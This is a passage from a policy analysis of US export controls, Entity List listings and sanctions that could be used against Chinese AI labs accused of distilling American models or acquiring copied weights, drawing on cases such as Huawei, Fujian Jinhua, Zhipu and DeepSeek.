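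Officials can still grant licences to a listed company's suppliers. Commerce listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, but between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion.

To get off the list, a company writes to the committee to explain why the listing was a mistake or what it has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that the request takes 15 hours to prepare. But removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

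Some companies have changed their conduct to get off the Entity List. The Chinese telecoms maker ZTE, which relied on American chips, came off in March 2017 after it pleaded guilty to illegal exports to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring technology, came off in October 2024, eight months after its listing. It had stopped doing business in dozens of countries where governments might use its products for repression.

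The US government could offer a distilling lab a similar bargain. Just Security proposes easing pressure on a lab that makes verifiable commitments to end its campaigns and dismantle its fraudulent accounts. American developers could partly check compliance by seeing whether the lab's known traffic stopped, but the lab might have switched to a reseller that is harder to detect.

### Which goods are subject to the EAR

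Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, as are American-made goods and most American software and technology anywhere in the world. For example, an American-made office chair in a Dubai warehouse is subject to the EAR, although its owner can normally ship it to China without a licence. The owner does need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List for all items.

Foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than a certain share of their value. For most goods going to China, that share is 25%.

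#### The foreign direct product rule

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can apply the EAR to foreign-made goods even if they contain no American parts. The goods must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. Nvidia, for example, designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. BIS can require a licence to ship those chips from Taiwan to China even though they never enter the United States.

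BIS used the rule much more aggressively against Huawei in 2020. Huawei designed many of its own chips and had TSMC make them, partly with American equipment. BIS extended the rule to cover such chips when Huawei was a party to the sale, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, though partly because it had sold its phone brand Honor. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

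This extended rule applies only to listed companies that BIS marks with a footnote. For an AI lab without a footnote, a listing covers only goods that are subject to the EAR for some other reason. Those goods still include the most advanced AI chips, because separate rules cover foreign-made chips bound for China. A footnote would matter more if the lab designed its own chips and wanted a foreign factory to make them.

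#### Does the rule exceed the statute?

Congress may not have authorised such a broad rule. The 2018 act lets Commerce regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but does not define that phrase. A critic can argue that a chip made in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company for a Chinese customer is not subject to US jurisdiction just because one of the machines in the factory was American, and that BIS has expanded its own power by treating it as if it were. Courts presume that statutes do not apply abroad, which supports the critic, and since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

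The government can reply that the act expressly covers foreign persons and shipments between foreign countries, so Congress meant it to apply abroad in some cases. BIS and its predecessors have also had some form of the rule since 1959, and Congress did not abolish it in 2018.

But before 2020 the rule mostly covered goods that were themselves sensitive for national security. The Huawei version also covers ordinary phone chips, and BIS wrote it two years after Congress passed the act, so the critic's argument is stronger against that version than against the control of advanced AI chips designed in California.

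Suppliers have little reason to test the argument in court. A foreign chip maker that defied BIS could lose access to American equipment, which is worth far more to it than one Chinese customer. Seagate, a hard drive maker, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million to settle allegations that it had broken the Huawei rule.

Allied governments have occasionally resisted US export controls on their own companies. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, a Dutch court refused to apply the American rule, and Reagan withdrew it within months.

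### What a listing stops and what it misses

An AI lab buys only some of what it needs from suppliers that a listing affects.

| What the lab needs | Effect of listing the lab |
|---|---|
| Advanced American chips | Suppliers will probably not get a licence |
| Ordinary American servers and network equipment | Suppliers need a licence, but the lab may find substitutes |
| Proprietary American software | Suppliers need a licence for new copies and updates, but the lab can keep using old copies |
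| Computing power rented from a data centre | Usually none |
| Goods bought by a subsidiary | None, unless BIS lists the subsidiary too |
| Published research, open-source software and open-weight models | None |
| Investment and bank services | None directly, though a listing may worry investors |
| Answers from American AI models | Unsettled |

For the most powerful chips, a listing may add little, because exporters have needed a licence to send them to any company in China since 2022. It makes more difference for slightly older chips. In January 2026, Just Security notes, the Trump administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to Chinese commercial buyers case by case instead of presuming denial. A lab listed on the usual terms would lose that case-by-case review. A listing would hinder smugglers less, because they already ignore the licence rules. A senior US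 official claimed in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

A lab that rents computing power never receives the chips. It sends its data to a data centre, perhaps in Malaysia, and gets back a trained model. Just Security reports that Chinese labs have physically carried training data to Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security has traditionally treated such rentals as a service, not as an export of the chips to the customer. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced restrictions on them in November, but these apply to companies based in China whether or not they are on the Entity List.

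Published information and software are generally not subject to the EAR, so a listed lab can still read American research papers, train models with free American software and download American open-weight models. Restricting such material would also hurt American researchers, who publish so that anyone can use their work.

Whether the listing covers the answers that a distilling lab wants is less clear. Online access to a model normally counts as a service, since the customer doesn't receive the model itself. But an answer may contain computer code or technical instructions, and sending those to a listed lab could arguably require a licence.

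In the reseller example, the question makes little practical difference. The US developer already refuses to sell to China, and the reseller that buys the answers is not on the list. BIS could list the reseller too, but its business is mostly accounts, which could easily move to a new company. Listing the lab would mainly make it harder for the lab to buy chips for training on the answers.

The company in the copied-weights example already has the chips it uses to run the model. A listing would make it harder to replace those chips or buy more to serve a growing number of customers, but would not stop it from using the model.

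### New subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

BIS has traditionally treated each listed company as separate from its subsidiaries. Exporters should be suspicious of a customer owned by a listed company, but that customer doesn't automatically face the same restrictions. Kharon, a risk-intelligence company that Just Security cites, found that Chinese technology companies had created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

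BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. BIS would no longer have to find and list each subsidiary, but exporters would have to investigate their customers' owners. That can be difficult in China, where ownership records are often incomplete.

Ten days after BIS published the rule, China announced broad controls on exports of rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers depend on heavily. In a trade truce that autumn, each government suspended its new measure for a year.

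The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to the latest round of trade talks. The matching periods suggest that the Affiliates Rule has become something to bargain with. As of early December, a listed lab can still buy through a new subsidiary, at least until BIS discovers and lists the subsidiary.

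Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover every arrangement. A listed lab could hold 49% of a company and leave the rest to friendly investors. The restrictions also pass from a listed parent to its subsidiaries, but not the reverse. Apex Enterprise Solutions, which BIS listed along with Megaspeed, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and its listing does not restrict sales to Alibaba itself.

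### Fujian Jinhua and Zhipu

The Commerce Department has listed a Chinese chip maker accused of using stolen American designs, and the company's plans collapsed almost immediately. It has also listed a Chinese AI lab that US agencies later accused of distillation, but that lab kept releasing models.

#### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a new, state-backed company that was due to make memory chips in a factory worth more than $5 billion. It had hired the Taiwanese chip maker UMC to develop the technology. The American company Micron sued both in December 2017, alleging that engineers who left its Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC had taken Micron's designs.

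Commerce added Jinhua to the Entity List at the end of October 2018. It argued that Jinhua's output, probably based on American technology, would threaten the survival of American companies that supplied memory chips for military systems. Days later, the Justice Department announced charges against Jinhua and UMC.

Jinhua could not start mass production without American equipment and the engineers who installed and maintained it. The equipment makers withdrew their staff, and UMC suspended its work on the project. Jinhua's plans stalled for years, although the trade press reported by late 2024 that it was selling older kinds of memory chip.

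UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and a San Francisco judge acquitted it in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that it had misused Micron's secrets. The acquittal did not automatically remove Jinhua from the Entity List, which has a much lower standard of proof. Commerce had severely damaged a company that the government later failed to convict, which is a reason to check the evidence carefully before listing a company.

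#### Zhipu

Commerce listed Zhipu and several affiliates in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI. Zhipu replied that the listing would not substantially affect its business. The Entity List does not restrict investment, so Zhipu was still able to raise more than $500 million a year later by selling shares in Hong Kong.

If Anthropic's report and the September advisory are right, the listing also did not stop Zhipu from distilling American models, but Commerce had not listed it for that. Commerce did not tell Zhipu to stop using false accounts or offer to remove it from the list if it stopped. A lab that expects to stay on the list regardless has little reason to change its behavior.

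Zhipu was still releasing models in November 2026. According to The Business Times, it launched GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, has about 3 trillion. GLM-5.5 had already been delayed, partly by safeguards against distillation, and a person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions on rented computing could push its launch into 2027.

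The warning about rented computing suggests that Zhipu still relied on advanced chips in foreign data centres almost two years after its listing. The listing had not blocked this access, so BIS had to deal with it separately.

#### Explaining the difference

The two cases suggest that a listing works best against a company that needs physical goods from a few American suppliers and can't replace them quickly. Jinhua needed specialised machines and regular help to keep them running, whereas Zhipu could rent computing power, use Chinese chips for some of its work and build on published research.

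But the companies differed in other ways too. Jinhua had an unfinished factory and no established product, whereas Zhipu already had working models, staff and customers. Jinhua also lost its main technical partner and faced criminal charges in the same week as its listing, which could have scared off suppliers even if Commerce had done nothing.

The effect of a listing also depends on its timing. When Commerce listed Jinhua, it cut off equipment that American companies had been free to sell. By the time it listed Zhipu, the United States had restricted advanced chip exports to China for more than two years, so the listing cut off less and Zhipu had had time to prepare.

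Zhipu's continued success shows that the listing did not cripple it, but does not rule out a smaller effect. Zhipu might have released larger models sooner without the listing, though nobody outside the company can measure that.

In 2019, Commerce listed SenseTime's main Beijing company over the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, yet SenseTime is also among the labs in Anthropic's September report. As with Zhipu, the listing was for something other than model theft and did not cut the company off from American models.

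### The withheld DeepSeek listing

Reuters reported in June 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that in 2025 the committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. According to the report, the Trump administration then held back the listings because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

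A vote by the committee has no effect on suppliers until BIS publishes the listing, so DeepSeek's suppliers could keep selling it anything they were otherwise allowed to sell.

If the account is right, the US did not withhold the listing for lack of evidence. A senior State Department official had already accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Because that accusation was about military support, listing DeepSeek would not necessarily have been a penalty for distillation.

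The administration had some reason to fear retaliation. In July 2026, after senior American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions and trade restrictions over distillation, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). China had already shown with rare earths that it could hurt American manufacturers.

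The government can use a withheld listing in negotiations by offering not to publish it. But this works only if DeepSeek knows what the government wants and believes it will otherwise be listed. There is no public sign that the administration made such an offer. The delay also gave DeepSeek at least half a year to stockpile equipment and find other suppliers, and the company could learn from the news report what to prepare for.

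Commerce does not appear to have listed any AI developer for distillation since then, either before or after Zhou checked in mid-October. The closest case is the November listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, but BIS based that on the risk of chip diversion. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies that Apex diverted any restricted chips (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

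BIS listed Apex and Megaspeed about two weeks after it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, so the truce evidently still allowed some listings that affected Chinese companies. But all seven companies in that notice were in Southeast Asia, and the administration may have found it easier to act against them than against a well-known lab in China.

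## Freezing property and barring dealings through sanctions

When Commerce puts a lab on the Entity List, the lab loses access to some goods and software but keeps its bank accounts, its investors and most of the services it pays for. Blocking sanctions affect all of these, because the Treasury freezes whatever the lab owns within US reach and Americans have to stop dealing with it.

### What happens after a designation

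OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, publishes the target's name, usually on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, and the sanctions take effect at once. An American bank that holds the target's money must move it into a blocked account and report it. The target still owns the money but can't use it without a licence.

US persons may no longer sell to the target, buy from it or provide it with services. If OFAC designated the lab in the reseller example, it would be illegal for the US developer to answer the lab's prompts or for an American cloud company to rent it computing power.

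These sanctions also affect people who are not American when they pay in dollars. If a customer in Brazil pays the sanctioned lab in dollars, the two banks involved will probably settle the payment through accounts at a bank in New York, and the New York bank must freeze the payment.

Under the fifty percent rule, the sanctions also cover any company that sanctioned parties own by half or more, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never named it. A sanctioned lab therefore can't avoid the sanctions by setting up a new subsidiary unless it gives up more than half of the ownership. OFAC adds sanctioned parties' shares together, so a joint venture is covered if two sanctioned labs own 25% each. Commerce's suspended Affiliates Rule copies this approach. OFAC's rule is based on ownership, not control, and it doesn't extend sanctions on a subsidiary to its parent.

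Many banks outside the United States follow these rules, even though they don't have to follow most of them, because they need dollar accounts in New York and one customer is rarely worth the risk of losing them. After the Treasury sanctioned Hong Kong's chief executive, Carrie Lam, in August 2020, she said in an interview that she had piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her, even though Hong Kong is part of China and has many Chinese banks.

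### Why some targets suffer more than others

The Russian aluminium producer Rusal sold much of its metal abroad in dollars and depended on foreign traders and lenders. When the Treasury sanctioned it and its main owner, Oleg Deripaska, in April 2018, customers and banks stopped dealing with it within days. The price of aluminium rose roughly 30% in two weeks, and European manufacturers complained. The Treasury repeatedly extended the deadline for winding down business with Rusal, and lifted the sanctions on the company in January 2019 after Deripaska cut his stake in Rusal's parent company to below half.

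Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, had much less to lose from sanctions. OFAC sanctioned it in January 2025 over the hacking of American infrastructure. The company told investors to expect little effect because its business was in China.

The accused AI labs fall between these two. Alibaba has shares traded in New York and cloud customers in many countries, so blocking sanctions could do it enormous damage, but they would also hurt American shareholders and merchants. A smaller lab that banks in China and publishes its models for free would mainly lose foreign customers, rented computing power and access to American suppliers.

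In the reseller example, the reseller is the most exposed to sanctions because its whole business is buying from American companies, but it is also the easiest to replace. The company with the copied weights doesn't need the US developer, and sanctions would affect it only if it wanted to sell the model abroad, rent foreign servers or take payment in dollars.

### The cyber sanctions order

Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in April 2015, remains the sanctions order that comes closest to addressing foreign theft of AI models. The original text, printed in the Federal Register (2015), covered "significant misappropriation" of trade secrets through computers for commercial advantage. It probably would not have covered ordinary model outputs.

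President Biden widened that clause in January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) replaced trade secrets with "intellectual property, proprietary or business confidential information". It also removed the requirement that an incident be "significant", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*. In June 2025 President Trump limited the order to foreign persons, as Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations' Requirements* explains. Any action against an American who lent a name to the reseller's accounts would therefore fall to prosecutors.

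To sanction the reseller under the main clause, OFAC would have to find that it took part in "cyber-enabled" activity from abroad, that this activity was likely to threaten US security or the economy, and that it involved misappropriation for commercial gain. Sending millions of prompts through false accounts is plainly cyber-enabled. Courts largely defer to the executive branch's judgement about the threat.

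Misappropriation is the difficult part to establish. OFAC takes the word to include obtaining something under false pretences, which describes the reseller well, but the order must also cover what was obtained. The government could argue that a closed model's abilities are proprietary information, and that the lab extracted them by collecting answers in bulk. The lab would reply that the developer sells those answers to anyone who pays and gives customers whatever rights it has in them. Just Security suggests instead treating distillation as misappropriation of "economic resources", but says only that the order "might reach" distillation.

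That caution seems right, but OFAC would have a better case here than a developer suing for trade-secret theft, because "proprietary" is a looser term than "trade secret" and judges usually accept the executive branch's reasonable readings of its own orders.

A separate clause covers the lab, since it applies to anyone abroad who receives or uses information for commercial advantage, knowing it was misappropriated. Evidence that the lab's own researchers ran some of the accounts would help show that the lab knew. Another clause covers people who materially support the activity, and OFAC could use it against a company that supplied the reseller with payment cards or false identities.

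In the copied-weights example, an intruder who broke in from abroad would fit the main clause almost perfectly. An employee acting alone in California would not, because the activity must originate abroad or be directed by someone there. OFAC could still sanction the foreign company under the clause on receipt and use, provided the company knew where the file came from. If the company had bought the weights from a broker who gave a plausible account of their origin, OFAC would have to look for evidence of that knowledge in the company's messages and the price it paid.

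### The 2022 Act on trade-secret theft

The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2023) took effect on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress every year on foreign persons who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" of US persons, and to sanction those the report identifies. The theft must also have contributed to, or be reasonably likely to cause, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

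| What the Act requires | Lab behind the reseller | Company with the copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| A US person's trade secret | Doubtful, since the developer sells the answers | Yes |
| Significant theft on or after 5 January 2023 | The scale is large, but may not amount to theft | Yes |
| Taking part or benefiting, when the target knew or should have known | Yes, if the rest counts as theft | Yes if it hired the thief, and probably if it bought the file |
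| A significant threat to US security or the economy | Arguable | Likely for a leading model |

The "should have known" standard matters in the copied-weights example because a company that bought the weights of an unreleased American model from a broker could hardly explain why it thought the sale was honest. A US court might lack personal jurisdiction over that company, as *Walden* suggests, but the Treasury doesn't need it to freeze the company's money in New York.

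The Act also covers anyone who significantly supported the theft, companies that the thief owns or controls, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. The president can waive sanctions in the national interest and must then explain the waiver to Congress within 15 days. The Act expires in January 2030.

For companies, the president must choose at least five of twelve sanctions. These include freezing their property, barring American banks from lending them more than $10 million a year, refusing them federal contracts, keeping their executives out of the country and adding them to the Entity List. For individuals, the president must both freeze their property and refuse them visas.

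#### How the government has used it

PAIPA went unused for three years. Morgan Lewis' *An Initial Look at PAIPA's Scope and Legal Risks* (August 2023) noted that the first deadlines had passed and that the president had not even delegated the power to a department.

The first sanctions came on 24 February 2026, against Russian targets. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen eight components of hacking tools and sold them for cryptocurrency to a broker that trades as Operation Zero. The State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury acted against the same three that day under Executive Order 13694, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The broker had bought the secrets rather than stolen them, so the case is a useful precedent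 for sanctioning a company that buys copied weights.

The second use concerned AI. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan, a start-up founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, and four entities connected with the incubator MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from the theft, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. MiraclePlus had only given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, which the department treated as significant support. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that this finding doesn't show that MiraclePlus took anything from Google.

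That is a broad reading of "support", and it should worry investors more than engineers, because a fund that backs a Chinese AI start-up now has a reason to ask where the start-up's technology came from. The fifty percent rule limits the consequences for the incubator's other start-ups, since incubators usually take small stakes.

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the sanctions chosen in October: a freeze on property, and bans on large loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and significant investment. The State Department had chosen the same five in February. They meet the statutory minimum, but the last four add little to an ordinary blocking order, because Americans already can't lend or send money to a company whose property they must freeze. OFAC gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and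 its funds, but gave no such period for Zhisuan.

In both cases, an American court had already convicted an insider with physical access to secret files, so neither case helps much with distillation. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions* adds that nobody outside the government yet knows how serious a threat has to be to count as "significant".

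IAPS has nonetheless recommended considering the Act against distillers, while Just Security would set it aside as duplicating other measures on weaker legal ground. Just Security has the better argument on distillation as the law stands. The amendment that IAPS wants to Huizenga's bill might not bring distillation under the Act, because its wording, "activity connected to the significant theft of trade secrets", doesn't quite match the Act's. The Act covers those who knowingly engaged in the theft or benefited from it, and a lab's lawyers would point to the difference. The Act needs no amendment to cover copied weights.

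### A new order for AI models

The president could avoid most of these definitional questions by declaring an emergency under IEEPA and describing the conduct directly. Just Security proposes an order on foreign misappropriation of the abilities of leading American models. OFAC could then sanction a lab for running a distillation campaign without having to classify the model's answers as a trade secret or proprietary information.

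The order would still need careful drafting, because a broad text would also cover academics and honest customers. The president could adapt the definition that Maldonado proposes for Congress, which requires both account fraud and systematic extraction. The reseller would meet the fraud requirement, and a second clause could cover the lab for knowingly using what the reseller obtained. To cover the copied weights, the order would also need a clause on acquiring or using a closed model's weights without permission, ideally with the "should have known" standard that Congress used in 2022.

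According to Just Security, a dedicated order would have two advantages over amending the cyber order. The dedicated order would state more clearly what the United States objects to. It could also contain measures short of a full freeze, such as barring American cloud companies from renting training capacity to labs on the Entity List.

The second advantage is smaller than it looks, because OFAC can already soften a freeze by issuing general licences, and the president can order other measures under the existing cyber emergency. The clearer message matters more, because a lab can change its conduct only if it knows what led to the sanctions. A new order would not help with published weights, though, because IEEPA's information exemption applies whatever emergency the president declares. The exemption probably applies to the 2022 Act as well, since Congress borrowed IEEPA's powers for it.

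### The two military company lists

The government has two milder lists for companies it connects with the Chinese military. Neither freezes any property.

OFAC runs the list of Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies under Executive Order 13959, as amended. Americans may not buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded shares and bonds, but may still do other business with it. To be listed, a company must operate in China's defence or surveillance technology sector. The fifty percent rule doesn't apply to the list.

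SenseTime's experience suggests that the ban can have little effect on a company. OFAC added SenseTime to the list in December 2021, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month, with help from Chinese state-backed funds. The ban would affect a lab that has never sold shares to the public even less. It would matter most to a company such as Alibaba, which has many American shareholders.

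The Pentagon keeps the other list under section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The list names Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, including some that help merge civilian and military technology. The Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with these companies since June 2026, and from June 2027 it must also avoid buying their products through other suppliers. Few Chinese AI labs sell anything to the Pentagon, but Just Security argues that calling a lab a Chinese military company could also affect its investment and academic ties in other countries.

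Some members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek to its list of Chinese military companies. For either list, officials would have to prove a military or surveillance connection, and evidence of distillation alone would not be enough. In 2021, a federal court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Xiaomi because it likely lacked sufficient evidence of a military connection.

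### Whom to designate

Sanctioning the labs themselves would have the largest effect, but would also affect the most bystanders and carry the greatest risk of Chinese retaliation. Just Security therefore suggests sanctioning executives, researchers and resellers first.

Individuals can be vulnerable to sanctions. A senior researcher may have savings in Singapore, a child at an American university or hopes of a job abroad. American companies couldn't hire or sign a contract with a sanctioned researcher. OFAC would need evidence about each person, but Anthropic has traced some accounts to named staff.

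Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly owned most of the company in 2025. If he still does, sanctioning him would automatically block DeepSeek too under the fifty percent rule, even if the government meant to target only him. OFAC could avoid this by issuing a general licence for the company or by naming other executives instead.

Resellers make attractive targets because they need American suppliers and have few political defenders. OFAC has experience with a similar business. In October 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, it sanctioned ten people and one entity over schemes in which North Korean IT workers defraud American companies. Such workers typically get remote jobs under false identities, so their helpers do much the same work as an account reseller. (OFAC could rely on long-standing sanctions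 against North Korea for this, and has no equivalent programme for distillation.)

A reseller can start again under a new name within days. OFAC should therefore designate the owner as well as the company, because the fifty percent rule would then cover any new company in which that person owned at least half. The owner could still put the new company in a friend's or relative's name, and the developer would again have to judge accounts by their behaviour.

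#### Cloud companies in third countries

The lab may also depend on a data centre in Malaysia or a bank in Dubai that has no American owners. Secondary sanctions target such companies. The US government can't order them to stop serving the lab, but it can threaten to cut them off from American banks and suppliers, or to freeze their property, if they continue.

The threat of sanctions has worked on Chinese banks. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's war industry. Many Chinese banks soon delayed or refused payments from Russia, and in March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were lower than a year earlier. But a bank with no US business to lose can handle the payments that other banks refuse. The Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from the US financial system in 2012 for dealing with Iran, and the bank remained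 a main route for Iranian oil payments for years afterwards.

Cloud companies that rent out advanced AI chips look more like the first group. They need American chips, software and customers, and many borrow heavily in dollars to buy the chips. Just Security recommends using this power only if the labs persist.

A third-country company could also face pressure from China. The country's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against them, and lets the government freeze assets in China and forbid business there. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) found that Beijing had used the law cautiously, mostly against defence companies with no civilian sales in China and against human rights advocates. Beijing might be less cautious if the United States tried to cut leading Chinese AI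 companies off from the rest of Asia.

### American companies that use a sanctioned lab's model

Many businesses prefer Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones, according to the AFP report *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told the German broadcaster DW that for 98% of customers a slight advantage in knowledge "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". If OFAC sanctioned Moonshot, many American companies would need legal advice on whether they could keep using its Kimi models.

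A company that paid Moonshot for answers or technical support would have to stop, as would an American cloud company that shared its revenue with the lab. A company that had already downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers would be in a better position, because it sends the lab nothing and asks it for nothing, and the information exemption may protect the download. Its lawyers would still worry, because the lab may hold copyright in the model and the licence is a contract with the lab.

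The terms of that licence could matter. Moonshot published its earlier K2 model under a licence that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. A company that complied would give a sanctioned party free advertising, which is close to providing a service. Sending the lab fixes for its code would be even riskier.

If OFAC sanctions an AI developer, websites that host its models will be the first to have to decide whether to keep offering them. When OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, the software platform GitHub took down the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Five weeks later, OFAC explained that Americans could copy, discuss and publish the code as long as they made no forbidden transaction, and GitHub restored it. A model-hosting site would probably take down a sanctioned developer's models too, since OFAC can penalise honest mistakes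 and the site earns little from any single free model.

OFAC could prevent much of this confusion by publishing guidance on the day it announced the sanctions. A general licence could allow Americans to keep using weights the lab had already published while forbidding payments, support contracts and joint development. The lab's model would stay popular in the United States, but the lab earns nothing directly from free downloads, so forbidding Americans to use their copies would harm them more than the lab.

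### Bessent's threat of July 2026

On 21 July, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". He was speaking ahead of talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In a post on X that week, quoted by Axios, he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crossed "the line into IP theft".

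Bessent did not say where that line was, which legal authority he would use or how a lab could avoid sanctions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell chips in China, thought the panic over Chinese AI had things backwards.

As of early December, the Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned any lab for distillation. The October sanctions concerned stolen files, but China's commerce ministry still called them "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News.

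An earlier threat of this kind had better results. In summer 2015, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to use its new cyber order against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. That September, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply by 2016, though the decline had begun in 2014, before the order existed. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

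The hackers of 2015 often worked for the Chinese state, which could tell them to stop. The AI labs are mostly private companies, and Beijing denies that they have done anything wrong. Bessent would probably have to persuade the labs themselves, and more than four months have now passed since his warning.

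## Restricting access to US models and computing power

A Chinese lab that distils an American model or trains on rented American chips depends on suppliers that must obey US law, and the government can order those suppliers to turn it away. Officials then don't have to persuade the lab to stop, win a case against it or find its money, but they need legal power over what the supplier provides. The Commerce Department's main power is over exports, so its power to restrict this access depends largely on whether a company exports anything when it lets someone in Shanghai use a computer in Virginia.

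### Answers and weights under export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that remote access to computing power usually isn't subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS gave this advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. It took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

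Access to a closed AI model fits that description well. But BIS had ordinary programs in mind, which don't write engineering advice on request, so a model's answer could be an export even if access to the model is not. The EAR define "technology" roughly as information needed to develop, make or use a product. Detailed instructions for a chip-making machine might contain such information, unlike a history essay, and a developer could need a licence to send them to China. Code written by a model is software, but most ordinary code can go to most Chinese customers without a licence.

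A distilling lab mostly collects a model's answers on mathematics, programming and general reasoning, which rarely need an export licence. BIS could write a new control on answers supplied in bulk, on the theory that a large enough collection is technology for building a model. The developer would then have to identify customers who were assembling such a collection, but it already closes those accounts when it finds them.

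A developer that sends a model's weights abroad exports them, even if they go to its own server in Ireland. It may also export technology without sending anything, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

### The withdrawn control on weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes the rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and certain non-public model weights. For weights, the requirement applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, which only the largest training projects reached, and exempted open-weight models. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied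 countries could still move controlled weights to most places if they met security conditions.

Companies would have had to comply with the main requirements from 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally deleted the weights classification in November 2026.

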